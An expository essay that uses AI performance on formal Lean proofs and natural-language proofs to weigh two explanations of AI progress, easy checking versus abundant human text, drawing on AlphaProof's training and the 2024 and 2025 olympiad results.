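# Formal and Natural-Language Mathematical Proof as a Test of Why AI Progresses

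## Formal proof, natural-language proof and the two explanations

A mathematical proof is an argument from definitions and accepted results that shows why a statement must hold in every case. AI systems now write proofs in two forms. A natural-language proof, or informal proof, is written in ordinary mathematical prose, and a person or another AI model has to read it and decide whether it is right. A formal proof is written as code in a language such as Lean, and a computer program checks it. In October 2026, OpenAI's public repository of AI-generated mathematics listed 719 main results, and The Indian Express reported that 300 of them, about 42%, also had versions in Lean.

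The two forms of proof bear on the question of why AI improves so much faster at some tasks than at others. One explanation is that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. Another is that it improves fastest where there is the most human text to learn from. Usually nobody can tell these explanations apart, because the tasks on which AI has improved most have both advantages. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, and a computer can test a new program. Contest mathematics has decades of problems and worked solutions, and many of the answers are numbers that anyone can check against a key.

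A computer can check a Lean proof, but people have written relatively few of them. There are many more proofs in prose, but grading one takes an expert, who can be wrong. Seeing which kind of proof AI masters first, and which kind it improves at faster after that, should therefore help us understand why AI progresses.

### One theorem in two languages

Take the claim that the sum of two even integers is even. An integer is even if it is twice some integer; that is the definition in Bates College's *Lesson Three* (2012), a teaching text on proofs, and the usual argument from it is short:

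> Let a and b be even integers, so that a = 2r and b = 2s for some integers r and s. Adding them gives a + b = 2r + 2s = 2(r + s). This is twice an integer, so a + b is even.

Here is one way to write the same argument in Lean. The statement is based on one in a tutorial by Zuse Institute Berlin (2024), but the proof is shorter than the one given there.

```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ)
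    (a_even : Even a) (b_even : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := a_even
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := b_even
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The theorem's opening lines introduce two integers, a and b, and the assumptions that a is even (`a_even`) and b is even (`b_even`). The claim comes after the last colon. Each `obtain` line then unpacks one assumption, so `a_even` gives an integer r with a = r + r, and `b_even` likewise gives s. The final line supplies r + s as the number whose double is a + b and uses `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple integer equations and inequalities, to do the remaining arithmetic.

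The word `Even` comes from Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and proved theorems on which most Lean proofs build. Without Mathlib, the user would have to define evenness first, as the official textbook for Lean does. Mathlib defines a as even if a = r + r for some r, rather than a = 2r. The difference wouldn't matter to a reader of the English proof, but it matters in Lean. According to the notes in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Even*, a copy of the relevant library file, the definition used to have the factor of 2, and several proofs now carry an extra step to convert between the two forms. Mathlib also contains the theorem itself. A tool generates it from the theorem that the product of two squares is a square, by swapping multiplication for addition so that r × r becomes r + r. The single expression `a_even.add b_even` can therefore replace the whole proof above.

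Lean's kernel checks proofs. Commands such as `obtain` and `omega` are tactics, small programs that build a fully spelled-out version of the proof, called the proof term. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms". In Lean, every statement is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and tests whether it matches the theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel will reject any bad term that a faulty tactic may produce. Likewise, a language model that writes Lean can guess wildly, because the kernel rejects the guesses that don't work.

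Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether `Even` means what a mathematician means by "even". The Lean manual distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem states. A statement that doesn't express the intended claim can still have a valid proof.

### Training, and what can serve as a reward

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) write in *Thinking Machines*, a review of the field, that models absorb most of their mathematical prose at this stage. They caution that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the patterns of reasoning in human writing, which may not be the same as teaching it to reason. Developers often follow pretraining with fine-tuning on selected examples, such as a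 theorem paired with a correct Lean proof.

In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model makes attempts, something scores them, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that earned a reward. This requires a way to score attempts, but no worked solutions to copy. A test suite can score a computer program, and Lean can score a Lean proof. Where no such check exists, developers can train a second model to predict which outputs people would prefer, and use its predictions as the score. The reward is usually a single signal at the end of a long chain of steps. A model that never succeeds has no rewarded attempts to learn from, which is one reason to do pretraining first.

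Pretraining relies on human text and RL on checkable answers. The two explanations differ, roughly, over which of these limits progress.

When a maths problem has a numerical answer, a few lines of code can check a model's answer against the correct one, but a proof has no final number to compare. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that almost all problems in the AIME, an American school contest, have numerical answers, while none of the Millennium Prize Problems do.

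A correct final answer is also imperfect evidence of a correct argument. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,062 prose proofs that six language models wrote for problems mostly of olympiad type, and 13 judges marked the proofs correct or incorrect. On problems with final answers, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by only 8% when the judges also required a valid proof, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%. A developer who rewarded o3 only for correct final answers would therefore have rewarded many invalid proofs.

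The judges also make mistakes. Two of them marked the same proof in about a tenth of cases, and they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p of about 5%. That error rate is fairly low, but about 84% of the problems were at high-school level and the judges often had a reference solution. Research proofs are harder to check. When Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on the proof and could not certify all of it. Hales then turned to formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines of proof scripts, according to The Indian Express. The amount of work involved helps explain why people have written so few formal proofs.

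### The two explanations side by side

The *verifiability explanation* is the claim that AI progress on a task depends mainly on how easily and reliably people or machines can check the answers. A well-known version is the AI researcher Jason Wei's "verifier's law". The *data-abundance explanation* is the claim that progress depends mainly on how much relevant human-written text is available to learn from.

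Hardly anyone denies that both factors matter, so the two explanations differ over which matters more. Yang and colleagues, who argue for more work on formal proof, make points that support each explanation. They quote the slogan "Good data is all you need" from the team behind NuminaMath, a model that won a mathematics prize for AI in July 2024, and observe that the natural-language approach had succeeded only where good data were cheap and plentiful. But they also argue that automatic feedback from a system like Lean can replace some of the human-annotated data. If that is right, a shortage of Lean proofs need not hold back AI systems that write formal proofs for long.

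Sorting tasks by both properties gives four cases:

| | Much human-made text | Little human-made text |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Final-answer problems | Formal proof |
| **Hard to check** | Natural-language proof | Choosing which new theorems are worth proving |

Final-answer problems should see fast progress on either explanation. Choosing theorems should see slow progress on either. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organization that develops Lean, writes in Asterisk that this last task may call for something like "taste". No program can score taste at present, and journals print the theorems that mathematicians settled on, with little about the ones they dropped. (Marblestone mentions an idea of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's, to measure how much mathematical knowledge a conjecture compresses into a short statement. If that worked, the task would become easier to check.)

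That leaves the comparison between formal and natural-language proof as a way to test the two explanations. If ease of checking matters most, AI should become better at formal proof than at natural-language proof, despite the small library of formal proofs. If the supply of text matters most, AI should remain better at natural-language proof, even though it is hard to grade.

Marblestone's essay also describes a similar diagram by David Pfau, a researcher at DeepMind. The diagram contrasts self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, with learning from massive data, and it treats mathematics as the exception that can have both. That seems fair for mathematics as a whole. But the reliable check works only on Lean code and most of the text is prose, so a developer who wants both has to translate between them. Until recently, translation was slow work for specialists.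 Hales now writes that "Autoformalization has become a practical reality in 2026", meaning that AI models can turn prose mathematics into Lean. As they do, the amount of Lean code grows, so formal proof may not stay in the "little text" column. However, the data-abundance explanation is not quite about text written by AI models.

### What a clean test would require

A clean test would give two models the same problems and have one answer in Lean and the other in prose. The models would have equal compute, both in training and while answering, and would differ only in the kind of proof they were trained on. The prose proofs would need strict graders, because lenient ones would inflate the prose model's score by accepting flawed proofs, which Lean's kernel would not do for the other model. Since both explanations concern the speed of improvement, the test would also need to repeat the comparison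 at several levels of compute.

Nobody seems to have published such a test, and published results only approximate one. Dekoninck and colleagues compared formal and natural-language proof on the same problems from PutnamBench, a collection drawn from an American undergraduate competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about 83% in prose, while Goedel-Prover-V2, the best Lean prover in their comparison, solved under 19%. The gap is large, but the two systems differ in almost everything, including their compute.

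*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer approximation, because it gave the same models the same theorems in natural language and in Lean. It used 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, half from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral qualifying exams. Three experts reviewed each Lean statement by translating it back into ordinary mathematics. GLM-5.1, a general-purpose model from Z.ai, proved 90 of the 100 undergraduate theorems and 75 of the 100 doctoral ones in natural language. In Lean, with eight attempts per theorem, it scored 0.44% on the undergraduate theorems and zero on the doctoral ones. GPT-5.5 did best in Lean, scoring 16% and 5%.

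This is weaker evidence for the data-abundance explanation than it first appears, because Pu and colleagues could not control what the models had trained on. One of the two most common failures in Lean was citing Mathlib results that do not exist, which suggests poor knowledge of the library more than poor mathematics. Nemotron-3-Nano, with only about 3 billion active parameters, reached 3.59% on the undergraduate theorems, well ahead of GLM-5.1, and Pu and colleagues tentatively credit the many Lean proofs in its later training. A model that has had little training in Lean will do badly at it whichever explanation is right, since the verifiability explanation concerns what happens when developers do train against the checker. Still, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialized prover, reached just 6.86% and 0.44% on the same theorems, so specialization alone did not close the gap.

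Formal provers also draw on natural-language mathematics. The training mix for the Lean model in *ProofOptimizer* (2025) includes natural-language problems with solutions and translations from prose into Lean, alongside Lean proofs. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a "massive gap in capability and efficiency" between formal and natural-language proving, and presents a prover that narrows it. Its method includes a model that turns natural-language proofs into Lean outlines for the prover to complete. When a system like this does well in Lean, the natural-language proofs account for some of its success, but its score does not show how much.

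## The verifiability explanation and AlphaProof

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a Sudoku, which is slow to solve but quick to check. His opposite example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone could propose in a second but which would take years to test for health effects. His law is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

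Wei believes this mainly because of how training works. A neural network learns through a long series of small adjustments, and it learns most when each adjustment carries a lot of information and the next one follows quickly. Quick, reliable checks allow both. He also points out that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. This second argument is weaker because, as Wei himself notes, a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have failed.

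The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy holds a similar view in *Verifiability*, where he asks to what extent an AI can "practice" a task. To be practiced, a task has to be resettable (the AI can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one). Where no such process exists, he thinks progress has to come from "weaker means like imitation", or from skills that happen to carry over from other tasks. Pretraining on human text is a form of imitation, so Karpathy directly disagrees with the data-abundance explanation on this point.

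Both versions allow for AI doing well at natural-language proof. Karpathy could say the skill carried over from problems with checkable answers. Wei thinks preparation can make a task easier to verify, for example by writing an answer key for a contest, and a detailed marking scheme might do something similar for proofs in prose. These allowances make the explanation harder to refute, but it should still predict that the same amount of training improves AI more at formal proof, because the checking there is already close to perfect.

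### How well Lean proof meets Wei's conditions

Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions, and Lean proof meets most of them.

| Wei's condition | Does a proof in Lean meet it? |
|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, as to whether the proof is valid |
| Fast: a check takes a few seconds | Usually |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes |
| Low noise: the check closely tracks the quality of the solution | Yes for the proof, but a statement can be wrong |
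| Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | No, unless the problem comes in parts |

The last condition is the difficult one. The kernel either accepts or rejects a proof, so an attempt that is one step short gets the same score as gibberish. Wei notes that most benchmarks share this problem, and that developers can get a graded score by averaging passes and failures over many examples. Averaging helps with a problem that the model solves one time in fifty, but not with one it never solves, because the average is then zero. Breaking a theorem into lemmas (smaller claims that together give the result) is more useful, although a person or a model has to find the right lemmas first. Lean can check each lemma separately, so a prover that has proved three out of four has made measurable progress.

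Wei's favourite example of his law is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses solutions, scores them and builds on the best ones. He mentions the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, whereas his team needed a day or two.

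This is good evidence for Wei's explanation, but it only partly applies to Lean. AlphaEvolve can improve in small steps because a slightly smaller hexagon is a slightly better answer. Lean's kernel doesn't give a theorem prover this kind of incremental feedback.

### Why a perfect checker can replace human examples

The central argument for formal proof is that a system with a perfect checker can make its own training data, without people writing the proofs. The system attempts many problems, the checker rejects every invalid proof, and the developer trains the system on the rest. The improved system then solves harder problems, which gives it new proofs to learn from.

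A checker has to be very accurate when most attempted proofs are wrong. Suppose a prover makes a million attempts and one in a thousand succeeds. Lean accepts about 1,000 proofs, all of them valid. Now suppose a model writes a million proofs in prose with the same success rate, and the grader is wrong 5% of the time, roughly the error rate of the human judges in *The Open Proof Corpus*. The grader accepts 950 of the 1,000 valid proofs, but also 49,950 of the 999,000 invalid ones. Fewer than 2% of the accepted proofs are valid, so training on them would mostly teach the model to write invalid proofs that the grader accepts.

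If the model succeeded half the time, 95% of the accepted proofs would be valid, and the same grader would be usable. So a perfect checker matters most on problems the model can hardly ever solve, which are also the problems a developer most needs in order to improve the model.

Asking several graders would help if they made different mistakes, but they may make the same ones. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician reports that every model she asked made the same subtle error about infinite-dimensional categories. A panel of those models would presumably have accepted the error.

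Another argument is that a model can't learn the answer to an open problem by reading human text, but a checker can still recognize a correct answer. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) points out that a discovery, by definition, requires ideas beyond what people already know. The usual precedent is AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It needed the rules of each game to determine who had won, but no human games to copy.

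### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's attempt to do in Lean what AlphaZero did in board games. DeepMind announced it in July 2024, and *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) described the method in Nature sixteen months later.

**Pretraining and fine-tuning.** The core of AlphaProof is a fairly small language model with 3 billion parameters. DeepMind first trained it on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, excluding all Lean code, and went over this material roughly 50 times. The model then learned Lean from about 300,000 state-tactic pairs taken from the human-written proofs in Mathlib. The state is Lean's record of the objects and facts available so far and what remains to be proved, and the tactic is the step the human author took next. In the earlier proof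 about even numbers, the state after the first `obtain` line contains the integer r and the equation a = r + r, with `Even (a + b)` still to prove. The Mathlib tactics came to only about 5 million tokens, one sixty-thousandth of the pretraining text.

The model outputs a list of promising tactics for the current state and an estimate of how many more steps the proof will take.

**Autoformalization.** A chess system can generate any number of games from the same starting position, but a prover needs a supply of theorems to try, and people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind therefore had a version of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model translate the statements of about 1 million natural-language problems into Lean. The model produced multiple translations of each problem, for a total of about 80 million Lean statements.

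To train the translator, experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand. DeepMind then had the model translate problems that experts had already translated, and had AlphaProof try to prove in Lean that the two versions were equivalent. Successful translations became new training examples. In tests just before the 2024 olympiad, the finished translator correctly translated 60% of 50 olympiad problems, including 81% of the algebra problems but only 33% of those in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement).

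Many of the 80 million statements must therefore have been mistranslations of the original problems. This hardly mattered for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that is either provable or not, and AlphaProof could learn from it. Many mistranslations are false, so AlphaProof spent half of its attempts trying to disprove statements, which in Lean means proving their negations.

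**Tree search.** AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. From each state it samples several tactics, runs them in Lean and gets several new states, each of which branches again. The tree grows much too fast to explore in full, so AlphaProof has to choose where to look. At a state s, it follows the tactic a with the highest value of

```
Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)
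```

Q is high when few steps seem to remain. If AlphaProof estimates that T steps remain, Q is 0.99 to the power T − 1, so ten remaining steps give about 0.91 and fifty give about 0.61. In the second term, π is the probability the model gave the tactic, N is the number of times the search has already followed it, and the sum runs over all the tactics b available at s. The remaining symbols, c and τ, control how much weight this term gets. The second term shrinks as AlphaProof tries a tactic more often, which pushes the search towards tactics it has tried less.

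When a tactic splits the goal into parts that all need proofs, AlphaProof works first on the part that looks hardest. It measures the length of a proof by its longest branch, so two parts that take three and five steps count as five steps, not eight. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. The rule also makes the reward slightly less pass-or-fail. Each tactic subtracts one point, so AlphaProof can rank valid proofs by length, but it still learns nothing from a failed attempt.

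In AlphaProof's reinforcement learning (RL) loop, a program called the matchmaker assigns statements, favouring those that AlphaProof has not tried much or solves only sometimes. It rarely assigns statements that AlphaProof already proves reliably, and it allows more search after each failure. When Lean accepts a proof or disproof, its steps become training data, and the updated model guides the next round of searches. DeepMind ran this loop for about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). The translation work took about 100,000 TPU-days, and fine-tuning on the human proofs in Mathlib took about ten.

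For the hardest problems, AlphaProof uses test-time RL, which means it keeps learning after it has seen the question. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. In an interview that a user summarized in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave the examples of proving the statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. AlphaProof then runs the whole RL loop again on the original and hundreds of thousands of these variants until it proves the original or runs out of computing time. Because the reward is pass-or-fail, the variants also help by letting AlphaProof earn rewards on easier versions before it solves the original.

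### The 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants have nine hours over two days. DeepMind froze AlphaProof's training before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, while a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, worked on the geometry problem.

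AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, two in algebra and one in number theory. These included the sixth problem, the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of test-time RL. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the official rules and gave all four full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), this score was at the top of the silver-medal range, one point below gold.

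The human translators gave AlphaProof only limited help, since in a side experiment DeepMind's own translation system produced correct versions of the same three problems that AlphaProof went on to prove. The time AlphaProof took is a larger qualification to its result, because no contestant gets three days for one problem.

AlphaProof also relied on Gemini to guess answers. Some olympiad problems ask for a number or a set of functions, and the answer has to be part of the statement that AlphaProof proves in Lean. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidates for each of these problems, and AlphaProof tried to refute each candidate with ten minutes of search. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth. This is the kind of guess-and-check that Wei describes, with a language model guessing and Lean checking.

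In *AlphaProof and the IMO*, the blog Lemmata examines the proofs closely and is less impressed than the score might suggest. Human solutions to the sixth problem establish general facts about the unknown function and build on them. AlphaProof's proof, which the blog calls "a complete grind", works through a very long series of cases. AlphaProof did find the key trick in the number theory problem, looking at remainders after division by ab + 1, but OpenAI's o4-mini could also solve that problem, in prose, when given the trick as a hint. Lemmata concludes that AlphaProof failed on the problems that called for the most creativity. That may be so, but we should expect a system rewarded for valid and short proofs to produce ugly ones, and these support the verifiability explanation as much as elegant proofs do.

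### What more computing bought

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems and 189 problems from PutnamBench. They varied the average compute per problem and reported the results by subject in their supplement.

| Computing per problem | Past IMO, all | IMO algebra | IMO combinatorics | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
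| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 13.5% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 17.6% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 20.3% | 56.1% |

Even at two minutes, AlphaProof did far better on the Putnam problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had proved 5.3%. Both systems learned by RL in Lean, so having a checker can't explain the gap. It presumably comes from the scale of the training and differences in method.

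Comparing AlphaProof with its own earlier versions is more informative. When the RL loop started, it had already learned from all the human proofs it would ever see, yet its success rate on all the test sets kept rising during the loop. By the end, it could solve about 30% of the past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search, a level that earlier versions couldn't reach with vastly more search. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for the verifiability explanation, because the gains came from proofs that AlphaProof itself had found and Lean had checked.

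AlphaProof's results in combinatorics are harder to explain by verifiability. Lean checks combinatorics proofs as reliably as algebra proofs, yet at the highest compute setting AlphaProof solved 73% of the algebra problems and 20% of the combinatorics problems. That setting uses 360,000 times as much compute as the lowest one, but it raised the share of combinatorics problems solved by only nine percentage points.

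One possible reason is that combinatorics is hard to express in Lean. The fifth problem of the 2024 olympiad asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid of hidden monsters. DeepMind's experts failed to translate it on the first day. As Lemmata explains, they had to define a strategy as a rule that takes all the earlier attempts, and the monsters found so far, and gives the next path. People find this idea natural, but it had no ready-made form in Lean. The automatic translator also did worst on combinatorics, so AlphaProof probably had fewer sensible combinatorics problems to practise on. If that is the reason, AlphaProof was short of data. Combinatorics problems may also just need more ingenuity, and the paper's results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

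Hubert and colleagues acknowledge other limits. AlphaProof's successes are in school and undergraduate competitions, where a fixed library of concepts is enough. Research often involves inventing new concepts, and they describe this step from solving problems to building theories as particularly challenging. They also say that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

### How much of AlphaProof came from people?

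The main objection to using AlphaProof as evidence for the verifiability explanation is that human text went into nearly every part of it. The prover began as a language model trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and it learned Lean from Mathlib. People wrote the million problems it later trained on. Gemini, also trained on human text, translated those problems, guessed the answers at the olympiad and wrote the variants for test-time RL. AlphaZero needed none of this. A supporter of the data-abundance explanation could say that DeepMind found a clever way to use the huge supply of mathematical prose, and that Lean's role was to filter the results.

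The usual reply is that almost none of the proofs AlphaProof learned from were human. David Silver, a senior author of the AlphaProof paper, and Richard Sutton make this point in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write that AlphaProof saw around a hundred thousand human proofs and that RL then generated a hundred million more, which would mean that people wrote about one in a thousand. (The ratio is rough. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes the hundred million as proof steps.)

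That figure somewhat understates the role of the human proofs. Throughout the RL loop, DeepMind drew 10% of the training examples from Mathlib. With a million training steps of 4,096 examples each, AlphaProof must have trained on each of the 300,000 human examples well over a thousand times. Still, the other 90% came from AlphaProof's own proofs, and repeating old examples can't explain why it kept improving at new problems.

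So the reply seems right about proofs. AlphaProof shows that a checker can largely make up for a shortage of human-written formal proofs, which should have held it back on the simplest version of the data-abundance explanation. The reply is much weaker on problems and pretraining. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it can't supply a million sensible things to prove, and a model that knew no mathematics would probably have succeeded too rarely for RL to start improving it. Hubert and colleagues do not report a version without the pretraining or one with far fewer problems, either of which would have helped show how much of the result depended on human text.

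AlphaProof also can't show that formal proof was the better route, because DeepMind published no comparable result for prose. DeepMind tried a natural-language system on the same 2024 problems, but said only that the results "showed great promise". General-purpose models were well behind at the time, and even in the first half of 2025, those that Lemmata tested solved only the easiest of the six problems. Formal proof's lead at the olympiad ended in July 2025, when general-purpose models reached gold-medal scores with proofs in prose.

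## The data-abundance explanation and the olympiad golds

The data-abundance explanation accounts for the 2025 golds simply, since the general-purpose models wrote their proofs in natural language, which has far more text to learn from than formal language does.

In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich (2025) explains this learning by comparing a language model to a game show that surveys 100 people, except that the model's survey covers "all available human text". He writes that over seventy years of AI research, "scaling compute and data beats clever engineering tricks", and he suspects that more scaling could be enough to get from school mathematics to research. The NuminaMath team's slogan about good data is a blunter version of the same view.

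Kontorovich takes his lesson about scaling from Richard Sutton, who is an awkward source for it because he also co-wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which presents AlphaProof as a system that learned mostly from its own proofs. Kontorovich thinks mathematicians will need formal proof whatever happens, because they can't build on thousands of AI-written papers they would have to check by hand. But that is a claim about which proofs mathematicians can use, and a model could get very good at writing prose proofs even if nobody had time to check them.

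### Why more text might be enough

One worry about imitating text is that small errors add up. Kontorovich supposes that a model gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole proof is right with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

By the same formula, the probability rises to about 37% at 99.9% accuracy per step and about 90% at 99.99%. A model that improves steadily at single steps would therefore seem unable to write long proofs for years and then become good at them rather suddenly. Real models also reread and correct their work, which should help further. So imitation is not permanently limited to short proofs, though we can't tell from this whether the improvement at single steps comes from more text or from better training.

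I think the best evidence for the data-abundance explanation comes from comparing Lean with ordinary programming.

A computer can check both code and formal proofs, so if checking were what mattered most, AI should have improved about equally at both. Instead, coding became a particular strength of language models, while Asperti and colleagues describe progress in formal mathematics as "significantly more difficult", despite the surface similarities. The supply of text would explain this, since programmers have published far more code than mathematicians have published Lean. There are other possible reasons, though. A program that passes seven of ten tests can earn partial credit, whereas an unfinished Lean proof earns nothing, and proving a theorem may be harder than writing a typical program.

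### How little Lean there is

AlphaProof's training data, from 2024 or earlier, give a rough idea of how much more prose there is than Lean code. The pretraining text was 60,000 times as large as the set of human-written tactics from Mathlib. That ratio only approximates the ratio of prose to Lean, because the pretraining text includes ordinary computer code and the tactics leave out Mathlib's definitions and statements. But even if only 1% of the pretraining text were mathematical prose, and all the Lean code in existence were ten times the size of Mathlib's tactics, there would still be 60 times as much mathematical prose as Lean code.

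The shortage affects definitions as well as proofs. Kontorovich wrote in September 2025 that he could not state in Lean most of the theorems he cared about, and that the formal libraries would have to grow by orders of magnitude before he could do research with them. His field is analytic number theory, where proofs run to scores of pages. In October 2025 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, found that Lean lacked the definitions needed to state many recent theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*.

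A missing definition is a worse obstacle for a prover than a missing proof. A prover can search for a proof and use Lean to check the result. But if nobody has defined the objects a theorem is about, the prover has no statement to work on. An AI model can write the definition, but Lean can't check that it matches the one mathematicians use. So Lean, which helped AlphaProof make up for a shortage of proofs, is much less help with a shortage of definitions.

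### The race between new mathematics and formal libraries

Kontorovich also argues that the gap may be growing. He supposes that mathematics and the formal libraries both grow exponentially, at rates δ and ε. If mathematics now has size M and the libraries have size L, then after t years the libraries contain this share of mathematics:

```
(L / M) · e^((ε − δ)t)
```

In 2025 he believed that δ was larger than ε, though this was only his impression. If he was right, and nothing changes, the share shrinks towards zero and the libraries never catch up. He concluded that AI would have to speed up formalization.

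If AI makes ε larger than δ, the libraries catch up after ln(M / L) / (ε − δ) years. Suppose mathematics is 1,000 times the size of the libraries. Catching up then takes about 35 years if ε exceeds δ by 0.2 a year, and about seven if the difference is 1 a year. In the faster case, a starting gap ten times as large would add only just over two years. The growth rates therefore matter much more than the libraries' current size.

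AI was already speeding up formalization when Kontorovich wrote. In September 2025, members of the Lean community discussed a proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number. An AI system called Gauss had helped to formalize the proof, working from a blueprint, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language. People wrote the blueprint, with a language model supplying some of the informal proofs, and revised it when Gauss got stuck.

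Later systems needed less help. In January 2026, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Harmonic's system Aristotle formalized proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro had found for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems were mostly easy for open problems, and some turned out to have known solutions. In May, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) described AxiomProver, which takes a problem in prose, translates it into Lean and proves it. Its maker, Axiom Math, said that five leading journals had accepted human-written articles containing its proofs.

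But the libraries still had large gaps. In 2026 the company Logical Intelligence formalized an AI-generated counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős, but its Lean proof assumed a deep theorem in number theory. That theorem takes more than 100 pages to prove and depends on a theory from the early twentieth century that mathematicians were still formalizing.

AI also speeds up the growth of mathematics. In October 2026, about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's repository had Lean versions, a far higher share than for mathematics as a whole. If most new mathematics were formalized at that rate, the libraries would cover a growing share of the field. But the repository also added 419 results that had no Lean version, and a Lean proof of one result need not provide definitions that other people can reuse. By late 2026, the shortage of people to write Lean proofs mattered much less than a year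 earlier, but the shortage of definitions was harder to fix.

### The 2025 olympiad

Four companies published results on the problems of the 2025 IMO.

| Entry | Proofs in | Solved | Time | Who checked the proofs | Who translated the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini Deep Think | English | 5 of 6 (35 points) | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | IMO coordinators | No translation |
| OpenAI, experimental model | English | 5 of 6 (35 points) | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former IMO medallists | No translation |
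| Harmonic, Aristotle | Lean | 5 of 6 | Days | Lean | Unclear |
| ByteDance, Seed-Prover | Lean | 4 of 6 | Days | Lean | Unclear |

Google's result is the best documented of the four. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the score and said that graders found most of the proofs easy to follow. The model worked from the official problem texts and explored several approaches in parallel before it answered. Kontorovich writes in a footnote that Google still used a separate geometry system, which seems to conflict with Google's statement that the model worked "end-to-end in natural language".

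OpenAI recruited its own graders, who had to agree unanimously on each score. The company said its model was not specific to the olympiad. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that the IMO had emailed the company about a formal version of the contest, in Lean, roughly two months earlier, and that OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language. Simon Willison quotes Brown's statement in a blog post with the same title as Google's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and adds that neither company used Lean.

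The two Lean entries are harder to compare with these. The mathematician Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American that someone had to rewrite the questions to suit the models, which then took days to answer them. She did not say who rewrote the questions. Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* presents its result as evidence that formal methods scale well. ByteDance's entry reached silver-medal level with four solutions.

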